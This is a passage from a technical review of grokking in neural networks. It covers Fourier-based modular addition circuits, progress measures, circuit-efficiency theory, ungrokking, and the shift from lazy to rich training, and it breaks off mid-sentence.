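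Networks trained from four more random initializations learned the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies that varied between runs. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and with other primes. It described the networks less well when dropout replaced weight decay. At the lowest dropout rate, cosines at the key frequencies explained only 71 to 74% of the variation in the logits, and the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

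### Three phases of one run

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it earlier in training using two progress measures. **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls as the Fourier circuit improves. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only those waves. It is low while the network relies on memorization and rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier circuit.

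These measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network shifts from memorization to the Fourier circuit while its training loss stays near zero. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and the Fourier circuit is more efficient, meaning that it can answer the training examples with smaller weights than memorization needs. Nanda and colleagues think that weight decay drives this phase because the sum of squared weights falls throughout it.

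On unseen pairs, the Fourier circuit raises the correct logit, but the weights that store memorized answers add noise to the logits. Test accuracy stays low until this noise is small compared with the lead that the Fourier circuit gives the right answer. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorizing weights, the sum of squared weights drops sharply, and accuracy jumps. When the researchers kept only the five key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier in the run than it did for the intact network, which supports this explanation.

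The measures depend on the key frequencies, which are known only once the network has finished training. To avoid this problem, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. The phases also vary in length between runs. All five runs had memorized the training data by about step 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times.

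Their experiments on other tasks show that a network can learn abruptly without first memorizing its training data. When a transformer trained on new five-digit addition problems at every step, its loss fell in sudden drops, roughly one for each digit of the answer. Training and test losses coincided because problems almost never repeated, so there was no grokking delay. Limiting training to 700 problems produced grokking, with the test loss dropping long after the training loss.

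### Hidden progress in sparse parity

Another explanation is that nothing useful happens during the plateau, and training wanders at random among weights that fit the data until it reaches a set that generalizes. Nanda and colleagues trace this idea to a 2022 essay by Beren Millidge. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, on a task that seems well suited to random search.

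The task is sparse parity. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, whose positions the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess with two correct positions and one wrong one matches the labels no more often than chance, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a guess is nearly right. The networks still solved the task, typically staying at chance for a long time and then improving rapidly.

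Several observations count against random search:

- For small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. A blind search through the weights would take a time exponential in n, since nothing in the network's starting weights favours rules that use only a few inputs.
- In a million runs, none succeeded near the start. A search by independent guesses would have its highest chance of finishing at the first step, with some very lucky runs.
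- Runs from the same starting weights finished at similar times even with different random samples of data. Different starting weights led to very different times.
- For larger n, the time grew faster than the power law for small problems predicted. Exhaustive search would have followed the same law throughout.

Making the network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas many independent searchers working in parallel would keep finding the solution sooner.

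Barak and colleagues propose another mechanism, which they prove for some simplified networks. They calculated that, for a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is slightly larger for the k relevant inputs than for the others. They call the difference a Fourier gap, and for k = 3 it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Each training step therefore enlarges the relevant weights slightly more than the rest. The output depends on a product of k inputs, so it hardly changes until all the relevant weights have grown. In one idealized network, almost all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%, and the share taken by the remaining improvement approaches zero as n grows.

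The experiments used the largest change in any weight since the start of training as a progress measure. This measure rose steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on random labels.

Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so they are much better evidence about why learning is abrupt than about why it is delayed after memorization. Barak and colleagues did see grokking with small fixed training sets and weight decay, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

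### A formula for the weights

Modular addition is simple enough to write down a solution without training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron with frequency k has three sets of weights, each a cosine:

- for the first number a: cos(w_k a + φ₁)
- for the second number b: cos(w_k b + φ₂)
- for the answer c: cos(w_k c + φ₃)

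The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways. The neuron adds the first two cosines and squares the result, which produces several terms, including cos(w_k(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying by the output weight turns this term into a wave in a + b − c with the phase φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃. If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ for every neuron, this phase is zero, and the waves from all the neurons peak together at the correct answer. The other terms keep their random phases and nearly cancel when there are many neurons.

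Gromov then trained such networks and found weights close to the formula, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. The same construction covers any rule of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b), such as a² + b². It doesn't cover x³ + xy² + y, the polynomial that the transformer of Power and colleagues failed to learn. Gromov's network also failed on it, never exceeding 1% test accuracy. He could not predict which rules a network can learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers.

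The weights of trained networks deviate from pure cosines in ways that depend on the activation function. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that the input weights of ReLU networks look more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. In networks built by hand, ReLU neurons were most accurate with square-wave input weights and cosine output weights, while squaring neurons were most accurate with cosines for both.

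### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can place numbers on the same circles and still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method found by Nanda and colleagues the clock, because it adds two angles. They also describe a second method, the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between two points on the circle.

Suppose a and b sit on the unit circle at the angles w_k a and w_k b. Their midpoint lies in the direction of the average angle, w_k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. Squaring a wave, or taking its absolute value, doubles its angle and removes the ambiguity, so the network recovers w_k(a + b) without multiplying one input by the other. However, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, so the signal almost disappears when the two points are nearly opposite. With p = 7, the pair 0 and 3 has a signal strength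 of 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2, so several frequencies together can cover all the pairs.

Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks used both. Periodic embeddings look much the same with either method, so one can conclude little from them about which method a network uses.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this weakness appears in the output of a two-layer ReLU network. If the network uses every frequency with evenly spread phases, its neurons together produce a peak at a + b and two peaks half as tall at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks would be at 6 and 3. The correct answer still has the highest output, and larger weights increase its margin. He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU after training.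 Accuracy stayed perfect with absolute values or squares, which can double an angle, but fell to about 4% with a cube or no nonlinearity, roughly chance for the 23 numbers they used.

### Other groups

Power and colleagues also used S5, a group of 120 permutations. The order of the two inputs matters in S5, so a circle can't represent its operation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) propose a generalization that replaces rotations with other matrices.

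A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of their combination ab. In the proposed algorithm, the embeddings supply the matrices of a and b, the neurons multiply them, and the output layer multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c. The logit for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace is largest when the final matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the formula of Nanda and colleagues.

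In a network trained on S5, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One was the sign, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. The other used four-by-four matrices. Removing the product of these matrices from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. The network learned the sign by about step 250, but the sign only narrows the choice from 120 answers to 60. It learned the matrices around step 50,000. Restricted and excluded loss, adapted to these representations, showed the same three phases as in modular addition.

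Chughtai and colleagues reported the algorithm in two kinds of network on seven groups. The number and choice of representations, and the order in which a network learned them, varied with its random initialization. Networks often learned representations with larger matrices, although the team had expected them to tend to learn those with small ones.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm networks use to compose permutations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the permutations of five and six objects, and concluded that they rely on the groups' subgroups instead of multiplying matrices. Because two careful analyses of the same permutation task reached different algorithms, the evidence for the Fourier algorithm in modular addition is stronger than the evidence for its generalization to permutations.

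### Does the circuit need weight decay?

The main objection to the three-phase account is that it depends on weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to zero, excluded loss never rose, so by their measure the Fourier circuit did not form. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values could not. With p = 53, the network failed to generalize at a weight decay of 1 but did generalize at 5.

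Gromov's networks, by contrast, grokked under plain full-batch gradient descent with no regularization, and they formed the same periodic weights. Their weight norms began to grow when generalization set in, so a cleanup driven by shrinking weights can't explain these runs. In a run with AdamW, Gromov's measure of periodicity rose from the beginning of training and kept rising quickly after test accuracy had reached 100%. Much of the cleanup in that run came after generalization, so the network did not need clean weights to reach full accuracy.

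The loss function may account for part of the difference. Gromov used squared error, which penalizes outputs that overshoot their target, whereas cross-entropy lets a network keep lowering its loss by enlarging its outputs. The loss function can't be the whole explanation, because the division run of Power and colleagues used cross-entropy without weight decay and still grokked. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the instabilities of adaptive optimizers act as hidden regularization in such cases.

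A second limitation is that, although restricted loss shows that a circuit is forming, the paper has no theory of how fast it should form or how good it must be before accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen. Gromov's explanation is that at some point the network can lower its training loss further only by learning the right features, but this doesn't determine when that point comes either.

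### Why training finds sines and cosines

Reverse engineering shows that a network uses waves, but doesn't explain why training produces them. Morwani and colleagues (2023) offered one explanation based on the margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the highest incorrect logit when the weights have a fixed overall size. According to the restatement in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), their theorem applies to a two-layer network with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. If the weights achieve the largest possible margin on the whole addition table, each neuron's weights must form three cosines of the same frequency whose phases satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, and the network must use every frequency.

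Gromov's formula is thus close to the form the best solution must take. But the theorem describes where a network trained on the complete table ends up, so it involves no test data and no delay before generalization. It also measures the size of the weights in an unusual way, as He and colleagues point out. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five of the 56 frequencies, so they had not reached such a solution.

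Work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on how training produces the Fourier algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. If the first number is fixed at a, the answer is always the second number shifted by a. Shifting a wave around the circle changes its phase but not its frequency, and waves are the only patterns for which this holds for every shift. When the weights start very small, these shifts determine the leading part of the gradient, so each frequency within a neuron grows almost independently of the others.

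The growth rule also gives weight decay a specific role. In each neuron, the strength of a frequency in one set of weights grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in the other two sets, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to itself. If all three strengths equal s and the phases are aligned, the rule becomes

ds/dt = Cs² − λs,

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The strength grows only if s is above λ/C. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold, and random differences in the starting weights decide which neurons pass it. In the experiments most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

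Wang and colleagues trained a network on 80% of an addition table, with a tenth of the training answers random. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training answers, including the random ones, and got no test example right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned nearly all the training answers and also generalized. At 0.0005 it generalized and ignored the random answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn. However, the derivation holds for small weights and nearly complete tables, and it describes how features begin to grow. In grokking, the long delay comes after the network has memorized its data, when the weights are no longer small.

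He and colleagues study how frequencies compete inside a neuron. Each frequency starts with a random strength and some misalignment between its input and output phases. As the misalignment shrinks during training, the strength grows faster. A frequency that starts strong and well aligned soon outgrows the rest, so one can often predict the dominant frequency from the starting weights.

They also followed a grokking run on addition modulo 23, training on three quarters of the addition table with a weight decay of 2. The network first memorized the training data with a blurred mixture of frequencies. Then the test loss fell sharply while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. In the last stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%. Nanda and colleagues reported a similar order of stages, but in this run the overall weight norm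 was still growing when the test loss fell. Pruning can therefore happen while the norm rises, if the dominant frequencies grow by more than the others shrink.

This run is a mild case of grokking. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. Three quarters of the table is in the training set, so about three quarters of the test pairs appear there in reverse order, and the network answers those correctly as soon as it has memorized the training data. Only the remaining pairs test generalization. He and colleagues read the times of the stages off the training curves. Their theorems concern the early growth of features and do not predict these times.

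## Competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits

Nanda and colleagues thought that weight decay favours the Fourier circuit because it is more efficient than memorization. In September 2023, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a theory for any task that a network can either memorize or solve by a general rule. It states three conditions that together are enough to produce grokking:

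1. The network can form both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and each fits the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same weight norm.
3. Training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly.

### How weight moves from one circuit to the other

Training with weight decay minimizes the sum of two terms:

L = average of −log p(correct answer) + (α/2) · P²,

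where P is the weight norm and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once the network has fitted its training data, training settles where the benefit of larger logits balances the cost of larger weights.

If two circuits both fit the training examples, their logits add up, and the training loss depends only on the total. The network can therefore produce less of the total with one circuit and more with the other without changing its training outputs. Such a shift changes only the weight penalty, so gradient descent continues it as long as it reduces the weight norm.

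To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the correct answer needs a logit of 10. A generalizing circuit that supplies the whole logit has a squared norm of 900, regardless of the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit needs separate weights for each example, with a squared norm of 0.5 per example, so its total squared norm is 2,700 for 5,400 examples. Each circuit's norm is proportional to the logit it supplies.

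The network memorizes first, so the memorizing circuit supplies all 10 units, at a penalty of 2,700. If the generalizing circuit takes over one unit, the penalty falls to 0.81 × 2,700 + 0.01 × 900 = 2,196. Shifting more units keeps lowering the penalty until it reaches 675, when the generalizing circuit supplies 7.5 units and the memorizing circuit 2.5. On an unseen example, the generalizing circuit raises the score of the correct answer and the memorizing circuit raises the score of a wrong one. The network's answer becomes correct when the generalizing circuit supplies more than 5 units, so a gradual shift can produce a sudden rise in test accuracy.

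### The critical dataset size

The cost of memorizing rises with the number of examples. Suppose a network has fitted its training data and one more example arrives. If the network already answers it correctly, nothing has to change. If not, the network must add weights to store the new answer. A general rule covers new examples without any change, whereas a memorizing circuit has to grow with nearly every one. The two costs are equal at the critical dataset size, which is 1,800 with the invented numbers:

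| Training examples | Squared norm, memorizing only | Squared norm, generalizing only | Generalizing circuit's part of the logit at the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 900 | 2.5 of 10 |
| 1,800 | 900 | 900 | 5 of 10 |
| 5,400 | 2,700 | 900 | 7.5 of 10 |

The weight decay strength α scales the penalties on both circuits equally, so it affects how quickly training moves weight between them but not the critical dataset size. If a task has few possible inputs, a dataset containing all of them may still be smaller than the critical size.

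Varma and colleagues tested whether the three conditions are enough to produce grokking in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The memorizing table had twice the norm of the generalizing one but a starting value that let it grow much faster. The generalizing table did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorizing table. The test loss stayed high when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and generalization was not delayed when both tables could grow equally fast.

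"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" (2023) proves that the less efficient circuit does not always survive. Suppose multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. If κ is below 2, as in the paper's invented example, the best solution is a mixture of the circuits. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes over. In a simple ReLU network κ equals the number of layers, so by this reasoning a network with two or more layers should not end up with a mixture. The theory allows either outcome for the transformers in the paper's experiments.

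### Measuring efficiency

The first prediction was that memorizing becomes less efficient with more data but generalizing does not. Varma and colleagues isolated memorization by training one-layer transformers on addition tables modulo 113 with random answers, which leave no rule to learn. They isolated generalization by training on large parts of the true table and keeping the networks whose logits consisted almost entirely of the Fourier circuit's waves. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random initialization.

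To produce a given logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more answers to store, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. Efficiency also varied considerably between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

Random answers are an imperfect substitute for the real task, because a network that memorizes true sums can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 together but must store them separately when the answers are completely random. The experiment therefore supports the two trends better than it supports any particular critical size.

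Within a single network, the circuits are harder to separate. The team attributed the Fourier waves in the logits to the generalizing circuit and everything else to memorization. They acknowledge that this method tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit. In one run, the network had memorized its training data by step 200. The generalizing circuit's logit had overtaken the memorizing circuit's by step 1,500, the test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both logits rose while the norm fell, so training was making the circuits more efficient as well as moving weight between them.

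### Ungrokking

If training favors the generalizing circuit only above a critical dataset size, a network that already generalizes should return to memorizing when it trains further on a dataset below that size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on small subsets. One set of experiments used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten runs for each.

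On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to near zero, although the networks had trained on those sums earlier. Training accuracy stayed perfect. Final accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero below a threshold subset size, which was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. These results matched the second and third predictions. In nine other tasks, training for 100,000 further steps on a subset often had the same effect, and in most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

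Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case, but the networks in these experiments received no new examples. The theory also predicted the threshold and that it would not depend on weight decay.

The first stage used the whole table, so these networks had not grokked in the strict sense, which involves a delay before a network can answer unseen sums. But they did have the generalizing circuit, which is what the prediction requires.

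Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper, discussed online whether other theories could have predicted the same results. He argued that a theory of slowly formed representations would predict no relapse, since the network already has the right representation. Explanations based on the starting norm or on loss spikes make no prediction about relapse. If training wandered at random among solutions, a network might lose the general rule even on unchanged data, but the team had not seen this, despite often training for much longer than grokking took.

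Later work did find relapses on unchanged data. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy dropped substantially when training continued long after grokking, both in a fully connected network and on modular addition. In the fully connected network, the paper links the drop to structures in the weights that memorize individual training examples. Circuit efficiency does not explain such a relapse, because under that theory the balance between the circuits should change only when the data change.

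### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might generalize late and only partly. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. It was their fourth and weakest prediction, because their theory also allows one circuit to dominate.

The experiment was difficult because networks take a very long time to generalize near the critical size, and because the critical size varies with the random initialization. The team ran ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. Of the 200 runs, at least six ended with clear partial generalization, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million steps and stayed there for another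 10 million. Then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%.

One hypothesis is that a plateau ends when training strengthens a new generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the previous one but slower to learn. This is consistent with the drop in parameter norm, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can explain any number of plateaus by assuming enough circuits.

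The two new phenomena also give different estimates of the critical dataset size. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach a test accuracy of 70%, while networks that started with the generalizing circuit kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Networks that started with the generalizing circuit also reached a lower training loss, so those with random starting weights had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

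### Subnetworks and learning speeds

Two papers from March 2023 had already described grokking as a competition. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the competing circuits among individual neurons. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, a task in which the answer depended on three of 40 inputs. At various points in training, they deleted the neurons with the smallest weights and counted how many they had to keep to reproduce the network's predictions.

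While the network failed on unseen examples, its predictions depended on many neurons. When it generalized, this number fell sharply, and by the end of training six neurons were enough to produce the predictions in three runs and eight in the other two. The norms of these few neurons began to grow rapidly just before test accuracy rose, while most of the others shrank. The total norm can therefore hide opposite changes in different parts of a network. Merrill and colleagues believe that the selective growth caused the transition, but they did not test this by preventing the growth.

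A natural interpretation of the number eight is that the network uses one neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of three inputs. Smaller designs with six and four neurons also exist, but training never produced the four-neuron design.

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, described the competition more abstractly. They treat a network as a collection of patterns, each of which answers a growing share of the training examples:

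p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−a(t − b))),

where γ is the largest share the pattern can reach, a is its learning speed and b is the time of its fastest growth. A quick rule of thumb comes first and generalizes well, but covers only some examples. Memorization follows. The last pattern to develop generalizes well, and the model assumes that training ultimately prefers it. Changing how much the first and last patterns can explain turns a grokking curve into double descent.

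In Power and colleagues' division task, the network learns one such rule of thumb early in training, that zero divided by anything is zero. This produces a small bump in test accuracy. Davies and colleagues also found that, with training time fixed, test loss fell, rose and fell again as they widened the network. However, their formula has enough adjustable parameters to fit many curves. It also doesn't explain why training prefers the last pattern, whereas circuit efficiency offers a measurable reason.

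### Smaller and larger networks

Asked how the results would change with network size, Shah expected the critical dataset size to shift but no major new behaviour, with a possible exception for semi-grokking. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, tested this on addition modulo 113. A transformer of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 sums, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorize more random answers. Together, the critical dataset size and the memorization capacity divide training into four types:

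| Amount of training data | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than the network can memorize | Partial memorization, then training and test accuracy rise together | width 8, 3,000 sums |
| Memorizable, but below the critical size | Memorization only | width 32, 2,600 sums |
| Memorizable and near the critical size | Semi-grokking | width 32, 3,000 sums |
| Memorizable and above the critical size | Grokking | width 64, 3,000 sums |

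The first type looks like grokking but has a different cause. The network can't store all its data, so it still makes training errors, and it corrects them by learning a general rule. Its weight norm rises as it learns the rule, whereas the norm fell in Huang and colleagues' grokking runs. They call the second type ungrokking, although networks of this type never generalized.

This scheme predicts double descent for some dataset sizes. With 2,600 sums, test accuracy first rose with the network's width, fell to zero between widths of 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 4,000 sums, there was no dip. Huang and colleagues then tested a harder rule, (a + b)², which should raise the critical size and deepen the dip. The results with 3,000 examples matched this prediction.

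Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition problems with subtraction problems that had random answers. To generalize on addition, the network had to be about 1,570 times larger than one trained on addition alone. They compare this to abilities that appear suddenly in large language models, but the comparison is only an analogy from a small artificial task.

Once there is enough data, network size seems to affect the time to generalize less than the amount of data or weight decay does. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations, of which 356 finished and 297 grokked. In a fitted formula, doubling the data divides the time to generalize by about four, doubling the weight decay divides it by 1.6, and doubling the model's size divides it by only 1.2. The weight norm at generalization was typically 42% of its value at memorization.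 This drop is consistent with a move to a more efficient circuit, but a theory based on shrinking weights also predicts it.

Kataria also reports that a weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalization, however long training lasts. That would contradict the independence from weight decay that Varma and colleagues found, but the boundary can't be strict. Only half of the 384 configurations had a weight decay of 1 or more, so at least 105 of the 297 networks that grokked had a weight decay below 1.

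### What the theory assumes about weight decay

In the theory, only weight decay favours the efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues call this the theory's biggest limitation, since networks can also grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. They did not test this suggestion, which would explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay but can still occur without any.

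The mathematics also fits real networks only loosely. Shah said the team expected a circuit's norm and logits to follow the power law with exponent κ, but that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this. He added that the measurements might be flawed, since some logits came from networks trained on random answers. Other numerical predictions had also failed. The theory predicts which circuit should win but not how long this takes, and the paper lists the delay's steep increase with less data as an unsolved puzzle.

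### Why the generalizing circuit is slower

Varma and colleagues assume the third condition. In their simulation, they made the generalizing table slow by choosing its starting value, and they say the cause of slow learning in real networks is an open question.

The theory has the same gap when applied to *Omnigrok*, which produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. Shah speculated that this task already has an efficient generalizing circuit and that the large norm makes it slower to learn, "for some reason I still don't know". A reader suggested that Adam's steps are small relative to large weights. Shah found this plausible but asked why it would slow generalization more than memorization. He suggested that it might slow both, making a normally unnoticeable delay between them long enough to see.

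Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, separately measured how long transformers of many sizes took to memorize random answers and how long they took to generalize on modular division when trained on half of the table. Small networks generalized without a delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorize, because they generalized faster than they memorized. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization time fell more steeply with size than generalization time did.

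Grokking became consistent near the network size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye extrapolated the trend to predict that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. These results support the idea of a race between the circuits. They don't show what makes one circuit slower, and the measured time to generalize includes any interference from memorization.

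*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proposes a possible cause, based on an analysis of two-layer networks trained with squared error. At first, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features, which hardly change. Weight decay keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error sends a weak gradient back to the hidden layer, roughly in proportion to the weight decay. This gradient builds the features that generalize. In Tian's experiment with 2,016 sums modulo 71, networks with a weight decay of 0.0002 grokked, while those without weight decay did not.

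Tian also derives a data threshold without comparing the efficiency of two circuits. For addition modulo M, the general features remain stable solutions if there are at least on the order of M log M training examples, out of M² in the full table. With too few examples, memorizing features can take their place. Near the threshold, the learning rate can decide the outcome. With 20% of the table modulo 127, training with Adam produced Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorization at 0.005. If the critical size depended only on efficiency, it would be the same at all three rates.

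## The change from lazy to rich training

In the first stage of Tian's analysis, the hidden features hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. In October and November 2023, two groups proposed that grokking occurs when a network memorizes its data in lazy training and moves to rich training only later.

### A network that trains like a linear model

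Let f(w, x) be a network's output for the input x when its weights are w. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output for x, and its entries act as the network's features. The output can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so training only changes how much each fixed feature contributes.

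In lazy training, tiny changes in the weights can change the output a great deal. Suppose a network has a single weight w and the output s(w² − 1), where s is a fixed output scale. The weight starts at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the target is 2. If s is 1, the weight has to grow to 1.73, and the slope of the output with respect to the weight grows by 73%. If s is 100, the weight only has to reach 1.01 and the slope changes by 1%, so training is lazy. Large starting weights have a similar effect. So does great width, because each of the many weights needs to move only a little.

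The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly two inputs affect the gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. The kernel stays fixed in lazy training. With squared error, gradient descent then approaches a solution known as kernel regression,

f(x) = f(w₀, x) + Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i),

where the sum runs over the training examples and the coefficients c_i take whatever values fit the training answers.

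Such coefficients exist for any answers, even random ones, if no training example's gradient is a combination of the others. Networks with many more weights than examples usually meet this condition. But the prediction for a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training example, and the starting weights determine this similarity before training begins.

Lyu and colleagues give an example in which the failure of lazy training is easy to calculate. A model has to complete a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its cells. It represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices of weights that start as the same multiple of the identity matrix. Near this starting point, the cell in row i and column j depends only on the weights at positions (i, j) and (j, i). Two different cells therefore have a kernel value of zero unless they are mirror images. Lazy training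 fits the known cells and puts 0 in all the others, except the mirror images of known cells. In the experiment, the training loss became small after about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The later solution uses the fact that every row of a multiplication table is a multiple of the same row.

### Polynomial regression without weight decay

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest network in which they could follow this change. The input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is ½(β · x)², which depends only on the input's position along one hidden direction β. Each neuron computes a weighted sum h of the inputs and outputs h + (ε/2)h². The network averages the outputs of N neurons and multiplies the average by an output scale s. Plain gradient descent without weight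 decay adjusts the neurons' input weights.

The initial kernel treats all directions alike and strongly favours linear functions. A lazy network therefore needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that can turn its weights towards β needs only on the order of D. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking when the number of examples was between these two amounts. With 50 training examples their network failed to generalize, with 120 it grokked, and with 500, its training and test loss fell together.

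For this network, the test loss splits exactly into three parts:

- an error in the overall size of the weights
- an error from poor alignment between the weights and β
- an error from any linear response, since the target has none

Early in training, the linear response grew because the initial kernel favoured it, and the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights began to align with β, the linear response shrank, and the test loss fell.

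A large output scale s lengthened the delay, and a small s removed it. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by s² so that the output initially changed at the same speed in every run. The longer delays therefore did not come from slower training overall. At extremely large s, the network stays lazy and never generalizes well.

The weight norm rose throughout training in this task. It also rose in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the table, again without weight decay. These runs are further counterexamples to theories that require a falling norm, but they are weaker evidence against circuit efficiency than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They compare the norm of the final weights with that of the starting weights, whereas Varma and colleagues compare the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logit.

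Kumar and colleagues also reinterpret the *Omnigrok* experiments, arguing that large starting weights delay generalization because they make the network lazy. In their two-layer network, doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four. On MNIST, reducing the output scale alone removed the delay that enlarged weights had produced. These results are good evidence for their explanation, at least in these networks.

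Another *Omnigrok* experiment, in which one network learned to imitate another, may not show grokking. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within a chosen cut-off of the target. Kumar and colleagues found that the same run seemed to grok with some cut-offs but not others, while its training and test losses fell together. This objection also weakens one of Kumar and colleagues' own tests, which varied the output scale on this task and measured accuracy with a cut-off of 0.001.

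### How well the initial kernel suits the task

Laziness delays generalization only if the initial kernel is bad at the task. A standard measure of the match is the kernel alignment,

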